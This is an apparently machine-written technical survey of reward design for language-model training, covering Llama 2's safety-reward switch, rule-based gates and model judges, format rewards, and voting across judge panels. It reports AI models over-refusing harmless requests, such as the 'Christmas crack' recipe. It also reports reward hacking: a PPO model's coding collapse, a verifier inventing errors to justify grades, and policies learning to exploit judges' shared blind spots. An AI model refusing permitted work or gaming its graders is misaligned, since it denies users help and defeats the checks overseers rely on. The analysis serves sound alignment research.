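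Tagging errors in either direction therefore cause problems. If a harmless prompt is mistakenly tagged, training pushes the model to refuse it whenever the safety model scores refusals higher. If a harmful prompt is not tagged, only the cutoff protects against unsafe responses.

### Whether the rule caused over-refusal

Llama 2 did refuse harmless requests, and Touvron and colleagues concede that their safety tuning sometimes "goes too far". They measured these false refusals with a classifier that detects refusals. As they added safety data, the false-refusal rate on ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from 0.006% (one case) to 0.05% (eight cases). On 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't, it rose from 15% to 27%. One of these prompts asks for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, which the model treated as a drug. The standard error of each borderline rate is about 3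 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance.

These measurements don't show that the switch was responsible. The experiment varied the amount of safety data but not the reward rule, and the paper reports no run in which a sum, a product or a single reward model replaced the switch. The experiment may not have used the switch at all. The paper describes the data as part of the reinforcement learning stage, but it also says the models were trained with the supervised fine-tuning procedure for two epochs. If the second description is right, the models learned from example responses and the piecewise reward was not used.

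Llama 2's over-refusal had other possible causes. The paper defines the switch for PPO, which Meta used only in the last round of training, after earlier rounds of fine-tuning on the model's best-scoring samples. Meta also trained the model to imitate responses the model had written under a safety instruction. Touvron and colleagues limited this technique to adversarial prompts because it caused false refusals on helpful ones. The default system prompt contributed too, and *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) notes that it was later deprecated because of its high false-refusal rate.

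The mechanism is still plausible, since the rule can give a refusal on a tagged prompt the highest reward. Refusals were concentrated on prompts that resemble tagged ones, as expected if the rule were the main cause, but extra safety data would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would take two runs on the same data, one with the original rule and one with a rule that also counts helpfulness on tagged prompts.

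Newer models still refuse some harmless requests. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, states in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

### Which parts later systems kept

Llama 2's rule has two switches, one based on the prompt's tag and one on the response's score. Later work has mostly kept only the prompt-tag switch.

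*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) introduced TARS, a method that uses a safety reward on harmful prompts and a general preference model on harmless ones, then multiplies the result by a format reward. The paper reports that splitting the rewards gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than using a single preference model for all prompts. This is some of the most direct evidence for switching rewards by prompt type, though it doesn't test a cutoff. TARS also reduces refusals by treating ambiguous prompts as harmless when scoring responses, which is equivalent to leaving them untagged in Llama 2.

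*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses different formulas for harmful and benign prompts. On harmful prompts, a safety model scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, and an extra reward is larger the earlier the harmful intent is recognized in the reasoning. On benign prompts, a different model scores refusal. This avoids one of Llama 2's problems, because the safety model's bias toward refusals no longer affects harmless requests, provided they are labeled correctly.

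Meta later used a version without a cutoff. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. The helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3. The third model, which predicted whether a user would react with a heart emoji, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. These weights set how strongly training pursues each goal across different prompts, and are not used to add up scores for the same response.

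In this design, the safety model does not score responses to the prompts in the other two sets. That could be a problem because the heart-emoji reward sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, which users rarely react to warmly. Han and colleagues relied on the safety prompts to counteract this bias. At a weight of 0.3, heart reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but safety scores fell at both of the weights they tried, and the model developed habits such as closing with "Bye! Sending Love!" A cutoff like Llama 2's might have caught some of the unsafe responses, but not the farewells, which are harmless.

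Other designs keep the prompt switch but aim to reduce the incentive to refuse. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a reward based only on safety can teach a model to refuse everything, and compares that reward with a hybrid one for safety, helpfulness and a low refusal rate. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards correct refusals of malicious requests and penalizes refusals of benign ones. On benign prompts, it also adds a helpfulness bonus for non-refusals that are better than average. The bonus is never negative, so a mediocre but safe answer is not penalized.

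A safety reward seems to increase refusals more for some starting models than for others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, measured refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. After ordinary GRPO safety training, the refusal rate stayed at 0.8% for Qwen3-4B but rose from 0.4% to 25.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their method, which uses different rewards for harmful and benign prompts, kept the second model at 0.4%. It also trains on safe reference answers, discards samples that carry little signal, and applies a KL penalty only on benign prompts, so we can't attribute the result to the switch between rewards alone.

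They also found that, with a yes-or-no safety reward, half of the groups of eight responses contained only unsafe responses and so gave GRPO no signal. Llama 2's rule would have avoided part of this problem, because its graded safety score still ranks one unsafe response above another.

### Replacing the switch

A prompt switch relies on the prompt to show whether an answer would be harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example where this fails. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound in two different ways. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded malicious.

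For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the reward for correct refusals on safety-related prompts with the product r = h·s. The safety score s is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for minor ones. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it declines clearly and offers useful alternatives. A safe but not very helpful refusal with s = 0.95 and h = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.19, while an equally safe partial answer with h = 0.7 gets 0.67. Llama 2's rule would score the two equally on a tagged prompt.

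The product also removes the jump. With h = 0.9, raising the safety score from 0.149 to 0.151 raises the reward only from 0.134 to 0.136. But the product lets helpfulness make up for a minor violation, so a borderline answer with s = 0.6 and h = 1 scores higher than a fully compliant one with h = 0.5. Someone must still decide which prompts are safety-related.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. Both model graders and human reviewers evaluated the models. The version trained with the product was safer on dual-use prompts, where a request could be innocent or harmful, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. These results support the new approach as a whole, but they don't isolate the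 effect of the product, because OpenAI also changed the supervised examples. The comparison was also with refusal training, not with a rule like Llama 2's.

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), replaces the switch with a limit on the policy's average harm. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximizes helpfulness subject to that limit. Because the limit applies to the average, the reward for a single response does not jump at a threshold, but many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones. The 2025 paper adds that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit.

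## Turning rules, verifiers and model judges into hard conditions

Llama 2's rule depends on a prompt tag and a single cutoff. Many later training recipes build a gate from several checks, using programs for whatever code can test and model judges for the rest. The developer has to decide the order of the checks and what reward a response gets if it fails one.

### The order of checks and the action on failure

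If every failure earns the same reward, the order of the checks affects only the cost, because a response has to pass all of them. Cheap checks should run first, since a response that fails one needs no further grading. If a judge costs one cent per response, a format check costs almost nothing, and 30% of responses fail the format check, running that check first cuts the judge's bill by 30%. Between two expensive checks, the one that rejects more responses per dollar should run first.

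*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes such a sequence. A response must contain exactly one marked reasoning section, followed by a boxed final answer for mathematics or a block of code for programming. A response that breaks these rules gets 0, and grading stops. Otherwise, a program compares the boxed answer with the known one or runs the code on 20 tests. Running code is the slow step. Compiling C++ can take up to 10 seconds and each test up to 4, so one bad program could take 90 seconds if the tests ran one after another.

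Stopping an agent's episode early also avoids generating the remaining steps. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes a training system that halts an agent when it writes a malformed tool call and gives the whole episode zero reward.

A failed check can earn zero or a negative reward. Under GRPO, the choice makes no difference if there are only two possible rewards, because normalization turns 0 and 1 into the same advantages as −1 and 1. It does matter when there are three. For example, if a group has one correct answer, one wrong answer and one malformed answer, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. If the malformed answer gets −1 instead, the advantages become +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the update no longer discourages the wrong answer. A harsh penalty for bad format therefore reduces how strongly the update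 discourages wrong answers in the same group.

### Meta's mixture of judges

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, combined reward models with a set of pass-or-fail judges because reward models sometimes score bad responses above good ones. On a prompt to simplify 9 · 12/7 · (−35/36), a response with the wrong answer, 15, scored 4.75, while one with the correct answer, −15, scored 4.59. On a prompt asking for a program that recognizes perfect cubes, a response that listed cubes from memory scored 1.8 and one that calculated a root scored 0.96. The paper labels the second program high quality, but it takes a square root instead of a cube root, so it rejects 27. The list in the first program contains a stray word that would stop it from running, so both programs would have failed unit tests.

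The method sorts prompts into five tasks and gives each task its own reward model and judges.

| Judge | How it reaches a verdict | Prompts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs unit tests | Mathematics and coding |
| Precise instructions | A program checks over 30 types of request, such as a set number of paragraphs | Instruction following |
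| False refusal | An 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for the purpose, detects refusals | General chat and user engagement |
| Factuality | A 70-billion-parameter model compares the response with a reference answer | Chat prompts that have a reference answer |
| Safety | Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, applies a list of unsafe categories | Prompts with harmful intent |

A sixth judge, for style, also covers the chat and engagement prompts. The model judges answer with one of two words, such as "safe" or "unsafe". To reduce randomness, Xu and colleagues take the more probable word as the verdict instead of sampling one. A response that fails any of its task's judges counts as a violation.

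#### Calibration against a baseline response

Each prompt has a baseline response, which can be a human-approved answer from earlier training data or an answer from the starting model. As in GR³'s chat experiments, the calibrated reward is the new response's reward-model score minus the baseline's, passed through a sigmoid. It estimates the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the baseline. Xu and colleagues calibrate the reward because raw scores from different prompts are not comparable and because a bounded reward keeps one extreme score from dominating the update.

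Calibration also keeps every passing response above every violation. One of the paper's good responses, a careful answer about little-known causes of sudden death, has a raw score of −0.44, so it would rank below a violation scored 0. Calibration raises its reward above 0. In the arithmetic example, if the correct answer is the baseline, the wrong answer has a calibrated reward of 0.54 and the correct one 0.50. The mathematics judge then sets the wrong answer's reward to 0.

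But the gap in reward between passing and failing depends on how good the baseline is. A response that passes every judge but scores 3 points below its baseline gets a reward of only 0.05, close to what a violation gets.

#### What a violation does in each optimizer

Xu and colleagues built three training algorithms around the judges. The first, a policy-gradient method called CRPG, applies a hard gate by giving any violation zero reward. It then subtracts the batch average from every reward, so if the average is 0.4, a violation gets a weight of −0.4, which pushes the policy away from it. A response that passes the judges with a reward of 0.3 also gets a negative weight, −0.1, because it is below average. CRPG also applies a soft gate on drift by multiplying the reward by a factor that falls as the policy makes a response more likely than the starting model did and reaches zero at a set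 limit.

CODPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. CODPO uses the highest-scoring response that passed as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring violation as the rejected one. If nothing passed, it skips the prompt. This choice of rejected response seems odd, because the violations that most need correction are those the reward model scores highly, such as the answer of 15 above. CODPO trains against such a response only when no lower-scoring violation exists.

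CRRAFT discards responses that violate its conditions or have drifted too far from the starting model. It then trains on the highest-scoring response left, weighted by its calibrated reward. If none are left, it uses the baseline response if that passes the judges, and otherwise skips the prompt. Han and colleagues later used CRRAFT in their heart-emoji experiments, choosing from four responses per prompt.

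A theorem in the paper states that, under some assumptions, the share of violations under CRPG shrinks towards zero as training continues. The theorem counts only violations that the judges detect, so it doesn't rule out responses that fool them.

#### Results with and without the judges

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on examples, then trained it with DPO for 3,000 steps. Starting from the resulting model, they ran each algorithm for 600 steps. Their PPO baseline used no judges and a single reward model, trained on the combined data of all the other reward models. All figures below are percentages, and "no examples" means the test prompt contained no worked solutions.

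| Measure | Starting point | PPO, no judges | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding), no examples | 15 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MBPP (coding), no examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 75 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
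| False refusals (lower is better) | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Safety violations (lower is better) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The paper describes the PPO model's collapse on coding without examples as severe reward hacking. When the prompt included four examples, the model solved 62% to 66% of the problems, so it could still program but had probably stopped presenting its code in a form the benchmark could run. CRPG raised accuracy without examples from 15% to 76%, which probably also reflects presentation, since accuracy with four examples rose by only one point. A unit-test judge is well suited to preventing this problem, because it gives no reward to code it cannot extract.

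PPO differed from the other runs in more than its lack of judges, so a cleaner comparison is the rerun of CRPG with every judge removed and everything else unchanged. In that rerun, accuracy on coding without examples fell after about 180 steps, much as it did with PPO, and the gains in mathematics were smaller. This is good evidence that the judges helped, although the paper reports the results only as training curves. The rerun doesn't show which judge mattered most, or whether adding the same verdicts to the reward would have worked as well as gating on them.

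The judges did not remove the trade-off between safety and refusals. CRPG had the fewest false refusals and the most safety violations, and CODPO had the reverse. One possible reason is that each response goes to only one judge, the safety judge for harmful prompts or the refusal judge for ordinary chat prompts. The method therefore relies on sorting prompts correctly, as Llama 2 relied on its tags.

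The abstract's claimed 7.4% improvement over PPO on AlpacaEval-2, a test of general chat, is also hard to reconcile with the reported scores, which imply gains of 1.1 points with CRPG and 18.4 with CRRAFT.

### Format as a gate or as a bonus

Nearly every recipe rewards correct format, because a response in the wrong format is hard for a program to read. Mistral gives 0.1 for the correct format and another 0.9 if the answer is also correct, but nothing for an answer in the wrong format. *MR. Judge* (2025), which trains a judge for responses to prompts with images, uses the same two numbers in a weighted sum. For single tool calls, GLM-4.5 gives a reward of 1 if the call has the right format and matches the reference call exactly, and 0 otherwise.

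| Response | Format gate with 0.1 for passing (Mistral) | Weighted sum (MR. Judge) | Conjunction (GLM-4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, right format | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correct, wrong format | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate and the weighted sum differ only for a correct answer in the wrong format. Even that difference can disappear, because a program often cannot find the answer in a badly formatted response and marks the response wrong, which gates the reward on format even if the developer never wrote a gate.

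The gate gives a wrong answer in the right format 0.1 more than a malformed one, while the conjunction gives both the same reward. With the gate, the policy can therefore learn the format even from groups in which every answer is wrong, which is useful early in training. With the conjunction, it learns nothing from such groups. Mistral's version of GRPO also doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the 0.1 keeps its intended size relative to the 0.9. Mistral then adds 0.1 for using the same language throughout and subtracts up to 0.1 for excessive length, so an overlong wrong answer in the right format can get the same reward as a malformed one.

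For tool calls, a small format bonus is the usual alternative to a gate. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds 0.1 to the reward when all required tags appear in the right order. GLM-4.5's stricter rule makes sense where software has to execute the call, since a nearly correct call may fail completely. But requiring an exact match for every field rejects some calls that would have worked, such as one that writes a city's name slightly differently.

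In longer tasks, *GLM-4.5* requires every call to have the right format and the whole task to be complete. A rule or a model judge decides whether the task is complete. An agent that formats each call correctly 99% of the time will make 20 calls without a format error 82% of the time. For 50 calls, this falls to 61%.

Gates also teach little about rare faults. The GLM-4.5 paper found that penalizing repetition, mixed languages and formatting mistakes during general training was inefficient, because these faults often appeared in fewer than 1% of responses. At a rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain the fault. To correct these faults, the model was instead trained on a set of prompts likely to trigger them.

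### Products with a judged factor

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs and a verifier model to grade them. Human experts scored sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier's first reward was format × score, where format is 0 or 1 and score is 1 minus the gap between the verifier's grade and the expert's.

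This left a loophole. The verifier could give a flawed proof the correct low grade, justify it with errors that did not exist, and still earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the errors were real and justified the grade. They then made its rating a third factor:

R = format × score × meta

Multiplying the scores means a correct grade can't make up for invented reasons. The average rating of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy. But the rating came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier was trained to raise it, so some of the gain may not reflect better explanations.

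The proof-writing model has to grade its own proof as well. Its reward is

R = format × (0.76 · proof + 0.24 · self-assessment)

where the self-assessment is itself a product of the accuracy of the model's grade and the meta-verifier's rating. The table gives the reward when the format is correct and the meta-verifier gives its full rating.

| Quality of the proof | The model's own grade | Reward |
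|---|---|---|
| Complete (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete (1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | 1 | 0 |

Here it is better to add the proof score and the self-assessment score inside the gate than to multiply them. If they were multiplied, every fatally flawed proof would earn zero and the model would gain nothing by admitting the flaw. With the sum, the model can still learn to recognize failure from groups of failed proofs, and no failed proof can outscore a complete one.

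The sum does reward giving up, but only when the model is unlikely to prove the theorem. Let p be the chance that it succeeds. A model that always claims success earns p on average, while one that writes an obviously broken proof and admits it earns 0.24, so giving up earns more when p is below 0.24. A model that judges its own proofs accurately earns p + 0.24(1 − p) on average, which is at least 0.24, so it has no incentive to give up.

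The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a very large search over candidate proofs. Like the benchmark results for Magistral and GLM-4.5, this result reflects the whole training recipe, so it is weak evidence that the reward formula itself helped.

### Adding judged rules instead of gating on them

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) breaks a safety policy into short propositions about a response, such as "the response contains language that judges the user". For each proposition, a grader model outputs a probability of "yes", which becomes a feature. Rules rank responses by which combinations of propositions are true of them. The method adds the resulting rule score to the reward model's score, so no single proposition can cancel the reward.

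Xu and colleagues also read the probabilities of two words, but use them to make a yes-or-no judgment. If the probability of a violation rises from 0.49 to 0.51, their reward falls to zero, while a sum changes only slightly. A sum suits propositions about tone, since a slightly preachy response should still earn some reward. It is less suitable for a proposition that should determine the reward on its own, such as whether the response explains how to build a weapon, because a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh it.

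Additive designs remain common. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models for safety with a reward that adds weighted terms for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a main safety term. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains judge models with GDPO. Other 2026 recipes still use gates. *FACES*, for example, uses one for format.

Both approaches depend on the grader's accuracy. The OpenAI paper reports that the choice of grader has a large effect and that the prompts need several rounds of revision. It used a model trained only to be helpful as its grader, which was more precise at labelling disallowed content. In *SAVeR$^2$*, the grader agreed more closely with human annotators when it had guidelines describing what a good response should contain.

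A rule can also be irrelevant to the prompt. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of applying an animal protection rule to a conversation about cybercrime. When the grader could answer only yes or no, its verdicts on such rules were unreliable. Giving it another option lowered the probability of both yes and no. An irrelevant rule adds noise to a summed reward, but in a gate it can reject a good response. The developer should therefore count "does not apply" as a pass or, like Xu and colleagues, run each judge only on suitable prompts.

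### How false rejects add up

When a response must pass every check, each added check rejects some good responses. If each check passes a good response 95% of the time and the errors are independent, five checks pass it 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time, and ten pass it 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time. For ten checks together to pass 95% of good responses, each would have to pass about 99.5% of them.

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose ten checks each wrongly reject 5% of good responses. If they all reject the same unusual responses, 95% of good responses still pass. In the worst case, each check rejects different responses and only 50% pass. A developer can measure the actual pass rate by running the whole gate on responses that people have approved, which is more informative than testing each check separately.

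Adding checks for other faults does little to stop a response that has one serious fault. Suppose the check for that fault misses it 10% of the time. Four more checks, each passing the response 95% of the time, lower its chance of passing only from 10% to 8%. They also lower a good response's chance from 95% to 77%. Several checks for the same fault can help more if their errors differ and the developer combines their votes well.

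False rejects do the most harm when nearly every response is good. If a GRPO group contains four good responses and the gate wrongly rejects one, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The three accepted responses get an advantage of +0.58 and the rejected one gets −1.73. Random mistakes mostly slow learning because they fall on all kinds of good response, but if the mistakes are systematic, the policy learns to avoid whatever triggers them.

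Xu and colleagues deliberately let their mathematics judge reject any correct answer that lacks the required closing sentence, and they argue that this teaches the model to follow instructions. That argument is reasonable when the prompt asks for the sentence and the fix is easy, but it would be a poor argument for a check that rejects valid but unusual proofs.

### All or nothing, or credit for each instruction

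Some prompts contain several instructions, such as answering in JSON, including two sections and avoiding commas. An all-or-nothing rule gives a reward of 1 only if the response followed every instruction. Fractional credit gives a reward equal to the share of instructions the response followed.

Xu and colleagues used the all-or-nothing rule on prompts with up to three instructions. They generated 30,000 prompts, had Llama 3 models of two sizes respond to each one, and kept the 11,668 for which some responses passed and others failed. The rest were probably too easy or too hard to learn from.

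The signal from the all-or-nothing rule depends heavily on the number of instructions. If a model follows each instruction 80% of the time, independently, it follows all of them 51% of the time when there are three. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses then contain no success, so the rule gives plenty of signal. With ten instructions, the model follows all of them 11% of the time, and 40% of groups contain no success.

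Fractional credit keeps those groups useful, because a response that follows nine instructions earns more than one that follows six. But a response that ignores the hardest instruction loses only a tenth of the reward. If avoiding commas makes the writing worse and the recipe also rewards writing quality, the policy may earn more by using commas every time. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would lose the whole reward for doing so.

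*Magistral* provides the closest direct test, comparing the two rules on code. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps, rewarding it either for passing every test or in proportion to the share of tests passed. With fractional credit, training was faster and discarded a third as much data because of identical rewards within a group. But the model finished 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and its responses grew longer more slowly. The report suggests that partial credit may have rewarded incorrect solutions.

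This somewhat weakens the case for partial credit on unit tests, though a 2% difference in one short experiment could be noise. It also provides little evidence about prompts with several instructions. A problem's unit tests all check the same program, which can pass many of them with a wrong method. Each instruction usually has value on its own, so a response that follows nine of ten is often nearly as useful as one that follows all ten.

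A developer can combine the two rules by gating on the instructions a response must follow to be usable and giving fractional credit for the rest. In the example above, the reward would be zero if the JSON doesn't parse, since the user's software couldn't read it. Otherwise, the reward would be the fraction of the remaining instructions that the response follows.

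## Voting rules for several judges and checks

When a gate combines checks for different faults, each added check rejects more good responses. A developer can also ask several judges the same question, such as whether a response is safe, and merge their answers into one verdict. That verdict can be right even when some judges are wrong, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

### How pass-or-fail votes combine

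A k-of-n rule passes a response if at least k of n judges accept it. Unanimity sets k = n, a majority rule sets k to the smallest whole number above n/2, and k = 1 passes a response that any single judge accepts. A veto rule rejects any response that fails one trusted check, whatever the other judges decide.

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of bad responses and reject 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three accept a bad response with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, and at least two accept it with probability 3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. A good response is rejected with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% if all three must accept it, and with probability 3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% if only two must.

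| Rule | False accepts | False rejects | Gap between good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% | 70 points |
| Unanimity (3 of 3) | 0.8% | 27.1% | 72 points |
| Majority (2 of 3) | 10.4% | 2.8% | 87 points |
| Any single pass (1 of 3) | 48.8% | 0.1% | 51 points |

The last column is the share of good responses that pass minus the share of bad responses that pass. It is largest for the majority rule. If the gate gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this is also the difference in average reward between good and bad responses.

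The majority rule also accepts 13 times as many bad responses as unanimity, which matters on hard prompts, where few responses are good. If 100 of 1,000 responses are good, the majority rule passes 97 good responses and 94 bad ones, while unanimity passes 73 good and 7 bad. If 800 are good, the majority rule makes 43 mistakes and unanimity makes 218. With these error rates, unanimity makes fewer mistakes only when less than about 28% of responses are good, so a developer who starts with unanimity may want to loosen the rule as the policy improves.

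Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, chose unanimity for judging database queries written by language models. They took the six best of 15 open models as judges, formed every committee of one to six, and compared the verdicts with the results of running each query on ten databases. Small unanimous committees of strong models cut false accepts while still passing many good queries, but the results depended heavily on which models were on the committee. They argue for unanimity partly because a person can review whatever the committee rejects. In training, there is no such review, and a wrongly rejected response gets a low reward.

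Real judges also differ in strictness. Judging the same assertions in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. When judges differ mostly in strictness, a majority vote tends to follow the middle judge, a unanimity rule follows the strictest, and a rule requiring only one pass follows the most lenient. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 88.9% of the assertions, so Gemini's vote could change the majority verdict on only the other 11.1%.

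If most judges are too lenient, a majority vote will be too. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 judges that tended to accept invalid outputs. With a threshold of eight votes, the largest error on any of six annotated generator models was 14.8%, not much better than the 17.6% of the worst single judge. When four "invalid" votes were enough to reject an output, the largest error fell to 2.8%. Six generators are a small sample, so four out of 14 is not a general recommendation. The result shows that the right threshold depends on which way the judges lean, which a developer can measure on labelled responses.

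### A blind spot that every judge shares

Now suppose that all three judges accept the same 5% of bad responses, perhaps because these contain a confidently stated false claim that all three models classify as true. Each judge still accepts 20% of bad responses overall, so it accepts 0.15/0.95 = 15.8% of the other 95%, where the judges' mistakes remain independent.

| Rule | False accepts, independent judges | False accepts, shared blind spot |
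|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| Any single pass | 48.8% | 43.3% |

Unanimity loses most of its advantage. On the hard prompts above, where 10% of responses are good, about 40% of the responses that pass unanimously would now be bad, compared with 9% if the judges were independent.

No voting rule accepts fewer than 5% of bad responses, because any rule that accepts a response when every judge accepts it will accept every bad response in the judges' shared blind spot. Adding judges with the same blind spot doesn't help. Unanimity accepts 5.0% of bad responses with either five or ten judges, but it rejects 41% of good responses with five judges and 65% with ten.

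Only a check that relies on different evidence can lower the floor. For example, suppose a program never rejects a good response and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones, independently of the judges. Giving it a veto would cut the blind spot from 5% to 1.5%. The floor understates the danger in training, because the policy can learn to produce more responses that fall in the blind spot.

### The jury theorem and its independence condition

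The case for adding judges usually rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, a 1785 result about majority votes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions: an odd number of voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability p above one half, and they vote independently. Under these conditions, each added pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. At p = 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three judges, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine.

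If p is below one half, the theorem implies that adding judges makes the majority vote less accurate. For example, if each judge independently misses a subtle flaw 60% of the time, a majority of three misses it 65% of the time and a majority of nine misses it 73% of the time. Judges that are accurate on average can still be wrong this often on one kind of response, so voting can improve average accuracy while reducing it on the hardest cases.

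Under the same assumptions, the reliability of a majority vote depends on its margin. If both options were equally likely beforehand, the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), where d is the difference between the two vote counts, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) explains. With 14 advisers at p = 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. A 2–1 vote is no more reliable than a single adviser.

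Independence here means that, once we know whether a response is good, one judge's mistake doesn't change the probability that another judge makes the same mistake. Language models are unlikely to meet this condition because developers train them on overlapping text and in similar ways. Some responses are also harder to judge than others, which makes judges err on the same responses even if they have nothing else in common.

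### Measured correlation between models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the two agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and size. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

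Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge that believes a wrong answer tends to mark it correct. This suggests that a larger judge may overrate a policy from the same family during training.

The most direct study of judge panels is by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in the third it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. To measure how much independent information the panel contained, the study used the formula

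effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. At φ = 0 the panel has k effective votes, and at φ = 1 it has one. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

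The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Even on the 319 items where all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The 5% blind spot in the example above gives a correlation of 0.21 between two judges' false accepts. A correlation of 0.39 would require a blind spot of about 9%, nearly half of each judge's false accepts. Kohli's 0.39 covers every kind of error, so the two correlations are not directly comparable, but the example is probably not too pessimistic.

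Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. That can't explain the whole result, since the same panel was worth 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance. Changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Using different companies' models helped little. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

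Other tasks show similar patterns:

- On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### A panel of small judges or one large judge

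*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of smaller models from different families with a single large judge. Across six datasets, the panel performed better, was less biased towards outputs from its own model families, and cost less than a seventh as much.
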